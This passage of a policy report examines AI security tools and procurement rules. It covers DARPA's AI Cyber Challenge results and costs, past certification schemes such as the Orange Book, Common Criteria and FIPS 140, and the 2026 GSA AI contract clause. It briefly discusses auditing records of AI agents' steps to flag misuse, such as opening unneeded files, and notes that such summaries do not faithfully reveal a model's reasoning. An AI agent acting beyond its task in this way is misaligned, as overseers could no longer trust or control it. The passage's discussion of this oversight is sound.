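These totals also combine seven systems. Trail of Bits' second-place entry found 28 flaws and patched 19 (Trail of Bits, 2025), so a user who installed only that system would find far fewer than 86% of the flaws. But the teams used models from 2025 and earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. AI has improved a lot since then, so the same systems with newer models would probably do better.

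The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organisers' database, count 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Every team found at least one. This is the best evidence that the systems could do more than solve the organisers' puzzles.

#### What $152 paid for

DARPA also reports that the teams spent about $152 per task, and compares this with the bug bounties that companies pay hackers for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Carney's slides, the figure is the cost per success. A success could be a crashing input, a patch, a verdict on a warning report or a bundle. A correct verdict on a report is worth far less to a company than a newly discovered flaw.

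The figure looks even less comparable because it probably counts many repeats, such as several inputs for the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final round. If DARPA divided that by the number of successes, it must have counted about 2,400. But seven perfect systems, each producing 63 inputs, 63 patches, 63 bundles and 13 verdicts, would have had only about 1,400 different successes on the planted flaws.

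The teams fixed 43 planted flaws, so the $359,000 comes to about $8,300 per flaw, though this overstates the cost because the teams duplicated each other's work. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and patched 19 flaws, or about $2,100 each. That is still cheap, but it is about 14 times DARPA's figure and excludes the engineers' salaries and the years spent building the systems.

### What entrants earned

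DARPA paid out $29.5 million in prizes: $7 million to small businesses in advance, $14 million to the seven semifinal winners and $8.5 million to the top three in the final. All of the money went to ten teams, in the following way:

| Team | Score in the final | Small business prize | Semifinal prize | Final prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | – | $2m | $4m | $6m |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $1m | $2m | $3m | $6m |
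| Theori | 210.7 | – | $2m | $1.5m | $3.5m |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | – | $2m | – | $2m |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $1m | $2m | – | $3m |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $1m | $2m | – | $3m |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $1m | $2m | – | $3m |
| Zellic, GrammaTech and PANACEA | Not in the final | $1m each | – | – | $3m |
| The other 32 teams | Not in the final | – | – | – | $0 |

The average payout for the 42 entrants was about $702,000. Of that, $333,000 came from the semifinal prizes, $202,000 from the final and $167,000 from the small business prizes. A team with average chances that did not win a small business prize could expect about $536,000. CyberScoop puts the starting field at 90 teams, probably including some that registered but never submitted a system. With 90 entrants, the average falls to $328,000.

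Few teams received anything close to the average, because 32 of the 42 got nothing. Teams that entered when the contest opened in March 2024 had until July to build their systems. Four engineers at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, would have cost $333,000 for those five months, the same as the average semifinal prize. A typical team would have roughly broken even on average, but with five chances in six of losing the whole sum. Many entrants presumably also wanted the reputation, or were doing the research anyway.

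Only 29% of the money depended on the final. Lacrosse scored 9.6 points there and earned $3 million in all, while the fourth-place team scored 153.7 and earned $2 million. DARPA used the earlier payments to keep teams going, and the $2 million semifinal prize paid for another year of work. The contest was therefore partly push funding, which makes sense if the funder wants start-ups to compete alongside university groups and large companies.

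The small business prizes also allow a comparison between choosing teams on paper and choosing them by results. Four of the seven companies that the judges chose reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 teams. The judges could evidently recognise a competent team, although the $1 million must also have helped. However, the three finalists they had not funded came first, third and fourth, while the four they had funded came second, fifth, sixth and seventh. GrammaTech, which had won 125 SBIR and STTR awards, did not get through the semifinal.

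The judges are only partly to blame, because some of those teams may never have applied for the small business money. Team Atlanta combined Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, so it would not have qualified as a small business and could not have won an SBIR award. If DARPA had kept to its original plan of funding only small companies, it would have missed the best system in the contest.

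The contest cost more than its prize money, which excludes the organisers' work and the help that AI companies gave. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of credit for the final (DARPA, 2025). The $29.5 million in prizes would have paid for about 29 ordinary Phase II awards from the Defense Department. The contest produced work from 42 teams, a public comparison of the best seven and open-source code from all seven, but it is impossible to say what 29 chosen companies would have built.

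### From contest scores to real use

Zhang and colleagues examined the finalists' code, the organisers' data and the teams' own accounts to learn why some systems beat others. They concluded that reliability mattered more than clever techniques. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of the round's seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. Lacrosse's system ran out of computing resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws, but a bug in its patch-submission component left it with 14 points for repairs, against Team Atlanta's 171.

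Many of the tasks were not very hard. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, a program that bombards software with altered inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in runs of up to six hours. Two simple AI coding agents together fixed 36 of the 63 when the researchers supplied an input that triggered each flaw. A system that had applied these ordinary methods reliably for the whole round would have finished in the top three. The more sophisticated techniques still mattered, because the contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed.

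Accuracy decided the other close result. Only 44% of the submissions from Theori's system were correct, and the penalty lowered its score by 16.3 points. Without any penalties, it would have beaten Trail of Bits by 7 points. Instead it lost by 8.7 points and finished third, which paid $1.5 million less than second place.

So a team's score is a poor guide to how good its methods are, since a zero may only mean that its system crashed. The score may be a better guide to how useful the system would be, because a buyer also needs software that keeps running. But the contest was stricter than ordinary use in one respect, since a company would restart a security tool that crashed on the third day.

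Even the automated checks on patches missed many errors. Zhang and colleagues had two people review the simple agents' patches by hand, and 20 of the 53 patches from one agent and 26 of the 57 from the other were wrong despite passing every automatic test. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The finalists' systems also produced bad patches, mostly at lower rates. A maintainer who accepted every patch that passed the tests would add new faults to the software, so somebody still has to read the patches. The review took two weeks of one person's time for a little over a hundred patches.

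The contest organisers also gave the systems test harnesses and a standard way to build each program, which real projects would have to provide themselves. They included five tasks without harnesses but did not score them. Many projects have no suitable harness, and writing one takes skill.

Cost is another obstacle. The systems ran on cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, whereas volunteer maintainers need something cheap that runs on one machine. Trail of Bits says that its system, Buttercup, is ready for production use and that people can download it and run it on a laptop. Zhang and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about the finalists as a group. They write that the systems are now open source, but that their computing demands and unusual set-ups still hinder adoption. Maintainers would also need to pay for language models, connect the tools to their own procedures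 and decide who checks the results.

At the award ceremony, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes, $200,000 for each finalist, for building the contest systems into software that critical infrastructure relies on. ARPA-H had committed $20 million to the contest's prizes and to moving the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Researchers at Georgia Tech have also started OSS-CRS, a project that aims to make the systems easier to run on ordinary open-source software.

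Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers of future contests plan for adoption from the start by working out with maintainers how the tools would fit into their projects. They also propose a separate track with a small computing budget, for tools that an individual developer could afford, and a simple baseline system that the organisers would enter. Such a baseline would have shown during the contest how much the competitors' extra engineering improved their results.

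## What happened when governments would buy only certified software?

A prize pays a toolmaker once, but a purchasing rule can create work for testers and toolmakers year after year, because every company that wants government customers must have every version of its products tested. The US government has run three schemes of this kind for computer security since the 1980s. They created an industry of testing laboratories, but whether they made computers more secure is much less clear.

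### The Orange Book

In the 1970s, the US military wanted computers that could hold secret files while people without a security clearance used the same machine. At first it paid contractors to build them. Late in the decade Steve Walker, a Pentagon official who had managed computer security research at DARPA, argued that the Pentagon should instead publish criteria for a secure computer, let companies try to meet them in the products they already sold, and have government experts check the results. This was a move from push funding to pull funding. Lipner (2015) describes what followed in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. He reviewed the criteria before publication and later managed a product that Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, designed to meet them.

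The NSA opened an evaluation centre in 1981, and the Pentagon published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The table lists the classes from the strictest down, with the number of product evaluations completed in each from 1984 to 1998.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A formal proof that the system's design matches a mathematical model of security | 4 |
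| B3 | A convincing argument that the design matches the model | 5 |
| B2 | A documented mathematical model of the security policy | 6 |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on files, which ordinary users can't override | 28 |
| C2 | Control over who can open which file, and a log of what users do | 32 |
| C1 | A weaker version of C2 | 1 |

In total there were 76 evaluations in 15 years, of fewer than 76 different products, because companies had new versions evaluated. The Pentagon's planners had expected companies to get through C2 quickly, add the labels for B1 and then go on to the higher classes, where they thought the important work was.

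The government employed the evaluators, so the companies' main cost was preparing for evaluation. Many companies thought they knew what the evaluators wanted because their own staff had commented on the criteria, but they were soon surprised. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controls access to mainframe files, as an example of a C2 product, but the evaluators rated it only C1. IBM had apparently left out a control that stops new files from containing remnants of deleted ones, because its engineers thought it would slow the computer down too much.

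Other disputes came from vague wording. C2 required control over access to "named objects", and the two sides argued about what counted as one. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries, one of which defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators asked for detailed design documents even at C2 and B1, where the written criteria required little. Companies hired people to write these documents, but the engineers who built the products did not use them.

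#### Why so few products reached the top

Evaluation in the highest class, A1, could take years. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, which reached A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 system, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Digital began planning an A1 system in 1981 and cancelled it in 1990, after customers had tried it. Lipner, who made that decision, judged the market too small. The hardware was nearly obsolete, customers were moving from shared computers to workstations, and export controls would have interfered with sales even to NATO allies.

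The government had led companies to expect a large market for secure systems, but its officials often didn't buy them. MacKenzie and Pottinger heard that calls for bids would include strong security requirements, which officials would then waive or weaken. Ordinary computers were cheaper than certified ones and several years newer. Each waiver might have been sensible by itself, but together they removed the demand that companies had invested to meet. Low sales also raised the price of certified systems, which made further waivers more likely.

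In 1987, a federal committee made a firmer rule for a lower class. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", it required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Companies had completed only 20 evaluations in all classes by the end of 1990, but they completed 56 from 1991 to 1998. Lipner thinks agencies met the rule by default, because most large companies had their standard operating systems evaluated and an agency would have struggled to buy an unevaluated one.

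But a C2 rating could mean little in practice. In 1996, the rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled. The Orange Book's criteria had stayed the same while computers changed. Schaefer, one of its contributors, points out in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers.

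#### The tools for proof

The A1 class created a small market for formal verification tools. The NSA's centre approved three of them, from the University of Texas, the research institute SRI and the System Development Corporation. Government security money was important in their development, but approval held them back. Their makers had to convert them to run on Multics, the mainframe operating system the centre used, just as people were moving to their own machines. Approved tools also became subject to export controls, which limited who could use them. Walker complained that the centre had "burned up everybody's energy" on the conversions without advancing the technology.

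The tools needed highly skilled users. A specialist with the Texas tool could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, about the rate the seL4 team managed two decades later. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. Nobody could verify a large system at that speed, so even A1 required a proof of the design but not a proof that the code followed it. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built one of the best-known theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI thought it was sensible, because a company would have released three or four new versions by the time anyone finished proving the code.

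Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's negatives outweigh its positives. The government was not a large enough customer to change how companies built their products, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the features the criteria required.

### The Common Criteria

The NSA's centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other governments set up their own schemes. A company that sold in both the United States and Europe then had to go through two evaluations. In the 1990s the governments merged their schemes into an international standard called the Common Criteria.

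The new standard, the Common Criteria, separated a product's features from the evidence that they worked. Under the Orange Book, a product needed both elaborate features and strong evidence to earn a high rating. This gave buyers a simple scale, but simple products could not rate highly even if they were very reliable. Under the Common Criteria, a company writes a "security target", a statement of what its product is supposed to do, or uses a specification that customers have written. It also chooses one of seven assurance levels, which determine how thoroughly the evaluators check the product. The company therefore has a lot of control over which promises the evaluators examine.

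The evaluations also moved to private laboratories. In the United States, the NSA and NIST formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in 1997 to run the scheme. By 2006 the country had ten accredited laboratories. A company picked one and negotiated the price. NIAP's own staff, called validators, reviewed the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

From 1 July 2002, agencies could buy commercial security products for national security systems only if the products had passed a Common Criteria evaluation or the cryptography tests described below. Officials could postpone compliance case by case if the evaluated products did not cover a need or lacked the latest technology. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reports that the number of certified products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation.

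#### Testing the paperwork

Most companies chose modest assurance levels. Of the 186 certified products listed in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), 181 were certified at levels 1 to 4. At those levels, according to the article, evaluators examined the development process and the documents but not the software. "You are testing the paperwork," said Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals.

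Paller was exaggerating a little. GAO describes laboratories testing security features, and NIAP officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But documentation did get a lot of attention, and one laboratory had found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated. GAO also reported that when a laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the company could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

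Companies could also shop around for an evaluator. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that companies were negotiating with evaluators and "walking down the street to a second evaluator" if the first one refused to give them what they wanted. Member countries accepted each other's certificates, and Paller claimed some foreign laboratories were easier than American ones. Shapiro wanted the whole evidence trail, including source code, to be public so that customers could check the results, but companies that kept their code secret were unlikely to agree.

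#### Old versions and missing evidence

Laboratory officials told GAO that companies took about six months on average to write the documents required before testing could begin. The price varied with the laboratory and the assurance level. Paller spoke of millions of dollars, which was probably the top of the range, and said $10,000 and a few weeks would be reasonable. Certified products also tended to be out of date. Of the 18 agencies that told GAO they had bought evaluated products, ten said the listed products were not the most current versions. NIAP tried to help by letting companies submit only the changes in a new version.

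Government review made the delays worse. NIAP lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005, and each replacement needed one to two years of training. Five to seven new products were entering evaluation each month. NIAP said in a presentation on its plans that it expected to run the programme with significantly less money and to start charging for validation. The private laboratories could grow with demand because companies paid them, but NIAP, which had to approve their work, depended on a budget that didn't grow.

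GAO found that NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that evaluations uncovered or the fixes that followed, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with the companies. This was the most serious gap, because without such data NIAP could not show that its evaluations made products more secure. GAO suggested that NIAP publish summary figures, which need not have revealed any company's secrets.

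According to Lipner, independent researchers who looked for flaws in commercial products from the late 1990s on showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. Member governments eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit, and replaced them with narrow lists of security features and specific tests for each. In 2014, NIAP stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the core of the Orange Book, were not worth their cost.

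Some participants had a higher opinion of the scheme. Fifteen of the 18 agencies told GAO that they had benefited from evaluated products, and 11 said that the list helped them choose what to buy. Six of the seven companies that GAO visited said that evaluations had improved how they developed products. These samples are small and self-reported, but companies that resented the cost had little reason to praise the scheme. The testing laboratory atsec (2006), which had a commercial interest in defending evaluations, replied to GAO that laboratories could reduce all four main problems and that its own evaluations already dealt with some of them.

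### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is much narrower than the other two schemes. It covers only cryptographic modules, the parts of a program or device that encrypt data and manage the keys. Federal agencies that need encryption must buy modules that have passed testing. NIST runs the programme with Canada's cyber security agency, and accredited laboratories check that a module uses approved algorithms correctly, can erase its keys and tests itself when it starts up. At the higher levels, hardware must also resist or respond to physical tampering.

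The narrow scope has helped the programme reach far more products. It has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which more than 1,000 are active, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page that the agency last reviewed in November 2026. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counts 23 accredited laboratories worldwide.

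Encryption is also unusually easy to test. A standard algorithm must turn the same message and key into the same output every time, so a computer can send a module test inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. NIST offers a free demonstration server where developers can practise before the official tests. Evaluators still have to inspect documents and source code, but the central part of the test leaves little room to dispute what the criteria mean.

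The requirements have also changed slowly. FIPS 140-2, the previous version, dated from 2001, and its remaining certificates moved to NIST's historical list only on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Equipment and staff training for that version could therefore remain useful to a laboratory for many years. Some companies now specialise in selling validated modules that others can build into their products. OpenSSL, whose free encryption software is very widely used, lets other companies put their own names on its certificate if they leave the module unchanged. One evaluation can then serve many products, which spreads the cost.

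#### The queue

Testing a typical software module takes two to four months, but the whole process takes about a year, according to Lawlor. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates 18 to 30 months and more than $200,000 in fees, laboratory charges and consulting. ABI, a market research firm, was writing about makers of dedicated security hardware, which probably explains some of the difference.

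Most of the wait is for government review. Lawlor estimates that about 15 people review the work of all 23 laboratories. The transition to FIPS 140-3, the current version, overwhelmed them. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, and NIST began granting provisional certificates to modules that had been waiting. Lawlor found that this did little to shorten the wait. In September 2025, 236 modules were in the government's part of the process, and the reviewers had issued seven certificates in about two months. At that pace, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

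The reviewers have since sped up, partly by reviewing some simple software modules less fully. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counts 854 records under the new standard by December 2026, an average of about 25 a month since February 2024. Some are probably provisional certificates.

The delay matters most when the technology changes. In April 2025 OpenSSL added algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, but it didn't get its certificate until 19 months later, in November 2026. By December 2026 only 23 of the 854 records covered the main new algorithms. Browsers already use one of them. Many organisations that must use validated cryptography are still waiting for their suppliers, even though the NSA is urging them to hurry. The rule was meant to keep weak encryption out of government, but it has also delayed the government's use of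 some of the strongest encryption.

A certificate also applies to one exact version of a module in one configuration, and it covers nothing outside the module. The blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) describes a certified YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, that was weaker than the consumer model because of a flaw in the self-tests that FIPS requires. A salesperson at a large manufacturer also told the blogger that more than 90% of customers who buy certified security hardware turn its certified mode off. That is second-hand and from one company, but if it is roughly true, many customers are paying for a certificate and not for the security it describes. The blogger still supports the rule "no validation, no purchase" as a minimum standard, because it drove a generation of worthless encryption products out of the market.

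NIST is now trying to shorten its validation queue through automation. Celi, Calis and colleagues, in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, acknowledge that reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. The project involves testing laboratories and companies including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, and aims to let organisations test their own products and report the results directly to NIST (NIST, 2026). It had a demonstration server by May 2025, but in April 2026 NIST was still presenting a plan for adoption, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026).

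Self-testing would give up some of the independence that the laboratories provide. That is reasonable for encryption algorithms, because a computer can easily detect a wrong answer, but much less so for tests that depend on the tester's judgement.

### Aircraft software

An airliner cannot carry passengers until an aviation authority certifies it, and buyers can't waive this rule. Manufacturers can show the US Federal Aviation Administration that their software meets the safety rules by following a guidance document called DO-178. The required testing depends on how much harm a failure could cause. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, engineers must show that their tests run every part of the program and that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

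Suppose a program applies the brakes only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected braking. One test with both conditions true would run that line of code. At its strictest level, DO-178 requires at least three tests, one with both conditions true and one for each condition being false while the other is true. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but engineers can meet the requirement with as few as 11 well-chosen tests.

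Manufacturers need tools that record which conditions their tests have covered, because nobody can check this by hand across a large program. They also need tools that help engineers trace each requirement to its code and tests. The 1992 version of DO-178 remained current for almost two decades, so toolmakers had a long time to recover the cost of a product.

The certification requirement for airliners is a regulation, so it applies to every airliner, whoever buys it, and an airline in a hurry can't waive it. Officials can make exceptions to a purchasing rule, however, and they are often the same people who need the product quickly. Demand for A1 systems disappeared through such exceptions.

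MacKenzie and Pottinger saw the effect of certified-only purchasing on formal verification in the 1990s. Security had been its main early use, especially in the United States, but they thought safety-critical systems such as aircraft and trains were taking over, and that Europe was playing a much larger role.

The comparison does not prove that regulation alone made the difference. Aircraft makers would test their software heavily even without DO-178, because a crash is public and very expensive, whereas a computer company's customers may never learn that someone has stolen their data.

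### What the certification rules achieved

The defenders' strongest evidence is the growth of the testing profession. Before the Orange Book, there was no standard way to get a commercial operating system's security evaluated. By 2015, 17 countries carried out Common Criteria evaluations and nine more accepted the results, so a company could have its product tested once and sell it in all 26. Some laboratories, including atsec, work on both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140. Few investors would have paid for so many laboratories if customers had not needed certificates.

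It is harder to judge whether the rules improved security. The kinds of access controls and activity logs that C2 required are now common, and Lipner accepts that the rules may have encouraged companies to add them. But companies might have added them anyway as customers connected their computers to networks, and there is no unaffected group of similar products to compare. The two or three fixes per evaluation that GAO reported are the most concrete benefit on record, although nobody published how serious the flaws were.

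An AI rule modelled on the Orange Book would probably run into similar trouble sooner. Good behaviour in a chatbot is even harder to define than a "named object", and developers would release new models before people agreed on a definition. Companies would then write documents to satisfy the evaluators, because documents are easier to check than behaviour.

FIPS 140 is a better model for the parts of AI assurance that have right answers. For example, a government could require a system to record an agent's actions in a standard format, or to prove that the model in use is the one the evaluators tested. A laboratory can check either requirement in much the same way next year, even if the model has changed completely, so a small company could build a tool for it without fear that the market would vanish. Rules about how well a model behaves are more important but much less stable, so building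 tools for them is riskier.

Three cheap measures might have prevented some of the failures:

- Agencies could publish every waiver, so that toolmakers know how much demand the rule really creates.
- Certifying offices could charge fees that pay for more reviewers as applications rise. The laboratories' capacity matters little if 15 people have to approve everything they do.
- Laboratories could report the number and seriousness of the flaws they find, without naming companies, as GAO proposed for NIAP.

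## What must sellers of AI to the US government now test and disclose?

The federal government's new rules for buying language models work mainly through contracts, whereas FIPS 140 relies on outside laboratories and certificates. The contracts require sellers to hand over documents and report certain changes, and they let agencies run their own tests.

### From an executive order to a contract clause

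In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

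In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, followed the order with M-26-04, a memorandum on these "Unbiased AI Principles". An earlier OMB memorandum, M-25-22, also concerns AI purchases. The first draft of the contract clause described below, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cites M-25-22 when defining "American AI systems" as those developed and produced in the United States.

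Orders and memoranda of this kind instruct agencies, so a company has to follow them only if its contract contains matching terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) and the Pentagon both published such terms in autumn 2026.

GSA's contract terms affect many sellers because other agencies buy commercial products through its standing contracts. Its AI clause, 552.239-7001, is mostly about keeping government data safe in language models, and a smaller part covers testing and disclosure.

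GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, an authorised departure from procurement regulations that an agency can apply to a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), by GSA's senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses, explains how class deviations work. GSA's contracting officers can use new wording immediately and must use it in new solicitations from a fixed date, which for the AI clause was 19 October 2026. They decide case by case whether to add it to existing contracts. A deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a permanent rule, with another round of public comment. Koses does not expect GSA to publish marked-up changes to its regulations, and suggests using AI to compare the old and new wording.

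### How the clause changed

GSA published its first draft of the AI clause on 6 March 2026 and planned to add it almost immediately to its main standing contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule. Sellers would have had 60 days to accept it, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period and postponed the change. It published a rewritten draft on 17 June, received more than 75 comments, and issued the final wording at the end of September.

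| | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any "artificial intelligence capabilities" | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys, if they are a material part of the product and handle government data |
| Documents | Seller identifies every AI system it uses in the work | Seller supplies documents on request, with an exception for trade secrets | Seller supplies documents and testing methods on request, and a summary of recorded steps for AI agents |
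| Notice of changes | Seller reports changes | 30-day and seven-day notices | Seven days after the seller identifies a material decline, plus time to test a replacement model |
| Government's right to suspend use | If the system breaks the Unbiased AI Principles | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Seller's liability for the cost of removing the system | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

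The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) counted six core duties in the March draft of GSA's AI clause, beginning with the disclosure of AI systems. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) covers the documents and notices in the June version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the protections GSA added for sellers that month, including the trade-secret exception, the first cap on removal costs, and a chance to fix a problem before GSA ends a contract for cause.

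The final version also narrowed the clause's scope in sellers' favour. The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses internally, unless the government also gets access to it or the contracting officer decides otherwise (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A consultancy that drafts its own reports with a chatbot therefore usually has no duties under it. The change spared many companies these duties, but it also removed them as potential customers for assurance tools.

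GSA also softened the standard for truthfulness. The seller must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritizes accuracy and indicates uncertainty. A seller can meet this standard by showing that its efforts were reasonable, even if the model still makes mistakes.

The final version is harsher on suspension, however. The June draft let the government stop using a model only until the seller had dealt with performance problems, and the final version drops that limit. The cap on removal costs gives sellers some protection if the government ends a contract for cause. On a $2 million order, for example, the seller would owe at most $500,000 in removal costs.

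### Who would need a tool?

Procurement requirements act as pull funding only if someone spends money to meet them. Some parts of the GSA clause give the agency a reason to spend, others give the seller one, and several give neither much reason.

#### Tests that the agency runs

The government can run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on the final wording, explains that the agency can run its own benchmarks on the system as its staff use it. The seller must make its best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this.

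Testing the system as staff use it matters because a product can behave differently from the model it is built on. Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot that looks up answers in its manuals. The developer's published scores are weak evidence of whether the chatbot finds the right page or invents a rule when the manual has none. The agency has to test the finished product with questions its claimants ask.

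The likely customer for evaluation tools is the agency, which needs a benchmark and a harness to run it. The seller only has to provide a connection for the harness. But the clause lets the agency test without requiring it to, so an official with no testing budget can skip it. An agency can also use a free harness, such as the UK's Inspect, and write the questions itself, which takes staff time and brings toolmakers no revenue.

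The contractual right could still help small evaluation firms, which usually depend on developers for access. It now gives federal agencies access to the working product. If agencies can extend that access to outside testers they hire, a firm could examine a commercial system without having to ask its developer.

#### Time to test a replacement

Developers often retire models, which forces agencies that use them to switch to new ones. Before a seller replaces or discontinues a model, it must make reasonable efforts to offer the successor alongside the old one, with documentation. The agency gets at least 30 days to compare the two if the successor is a major version, and at least 15 if it is a minor one.

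Many sellers build on another company's model and can't control when it is discontinued. These sellers must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make their best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.

Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire the model on 30 November, 61 days later. If a seller had taken the full five business days to pass this on, an agency would have had about 54 days. That is plenty for an agency that already has a set of tests, which it can run on the old and new models in an afternoon before spending the remaining time reading the failures. An agency that still has to decide what to test could easily use up most of the period.

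This is the best reason in the clause to buy an evaluation tool, because the agency can reuse the same tests each time a model is replaced. It is also a reason to choose a tool that doesn't belong to a model developer. OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of its evaluation dashboard for the same day, 30 November, so a customer that kept its tests there would have had to move them while also checking a new model.

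#### Notice that a model has got worse

The seller must tell the agency within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the seller evaluated it and any harm found. Sellers seem to need a monitoring tool for this, because models can change without a new version number.

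Small declines are also hard to detect without a lot of testing. Suppose the benefits chatbot answered 90% of a set of test questions correctly in October and 87% in November. Part of that difference may be chance, and if the two runs are separate samples of n questions each, the usual measure of the chance variation is:

standard error = √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / n]

With 500 questions in each run, random variation is about 2 percentage points, so a 3-point drop could easily be luck. With 2,000 questions it is about 1 point, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A seller who wants to detect a drop of this size therefore needs to run thousands of questions regularly.

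The seven-day notice period starts only when the seller identifies a decline, so a seller that never checks has nothing to report. Because a company that tests every week will have more declines to report than one that rarely tests, the notice rule by itself gives sellers a reason to test less. Requiring tests on a fixed schedule, with the results sent to the agency, would remove that incentive.

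Agencies could also use a change detector like stampr-AI to learn when to rerun their tests and whether a seller has failed to mention a change. That would make agencies customers for these tools and give sellers more reason to buy them too, to find problems before their customers do.

#### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent may take dozens of steps between a request and a result. The clause requires sellers to provide a summary of the intermediate steps the system recorded, the models that handled the request, the sources the system retrieved and the access human reviewers had. The agency must be able to collect this information and an audit trail for administrators through a documented software interface.

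This resembles the kind of requirement that worked for FIPS 140, because a tester only has to check records. The seller is the customer for software that makes the records, and the agency, or a firm it hires, needs software that reads them and flags failures, such as an agent opening a file it had no reason to open.

The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, so a seller whose product keeps few records has little to hand over. If a product lacks a required capability when the contract starts, the seller can promise its best efforts to develop it and offer a temporary substitute. The clause includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning," so an agency can learn from the summary that an agent sent an email but may not learn why.

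#### Paperwork

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, sellers show that they comply by passing the terms on to subcontractors, collecting subcontractors' attestations and documenting how they chose and oversaw them. They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. On request, they must provide documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles. At the end of the contract, they must delete the government's data, including any model weights fine-tuned on it, and give the agency a written record of the deletion.

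Most of these requirements create work for sellers, and a company with many subcontractors may well buy software to track it. That software manages documents but doesn't measure how an AI system behaves. An attestation from a subcontractor is also only as reliable as the subcontractor's own testing.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon's guidance is narrower than GSA's clause and concerns the Unbiased AI Principles. In a memorandum of 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, who directs defence pricing, contracting and acquisition policy, reminded buyers that the White House directives are mandatory and gave them three templates:

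- a memorandum in which the office that needs the AI chooses what the seller must disclose
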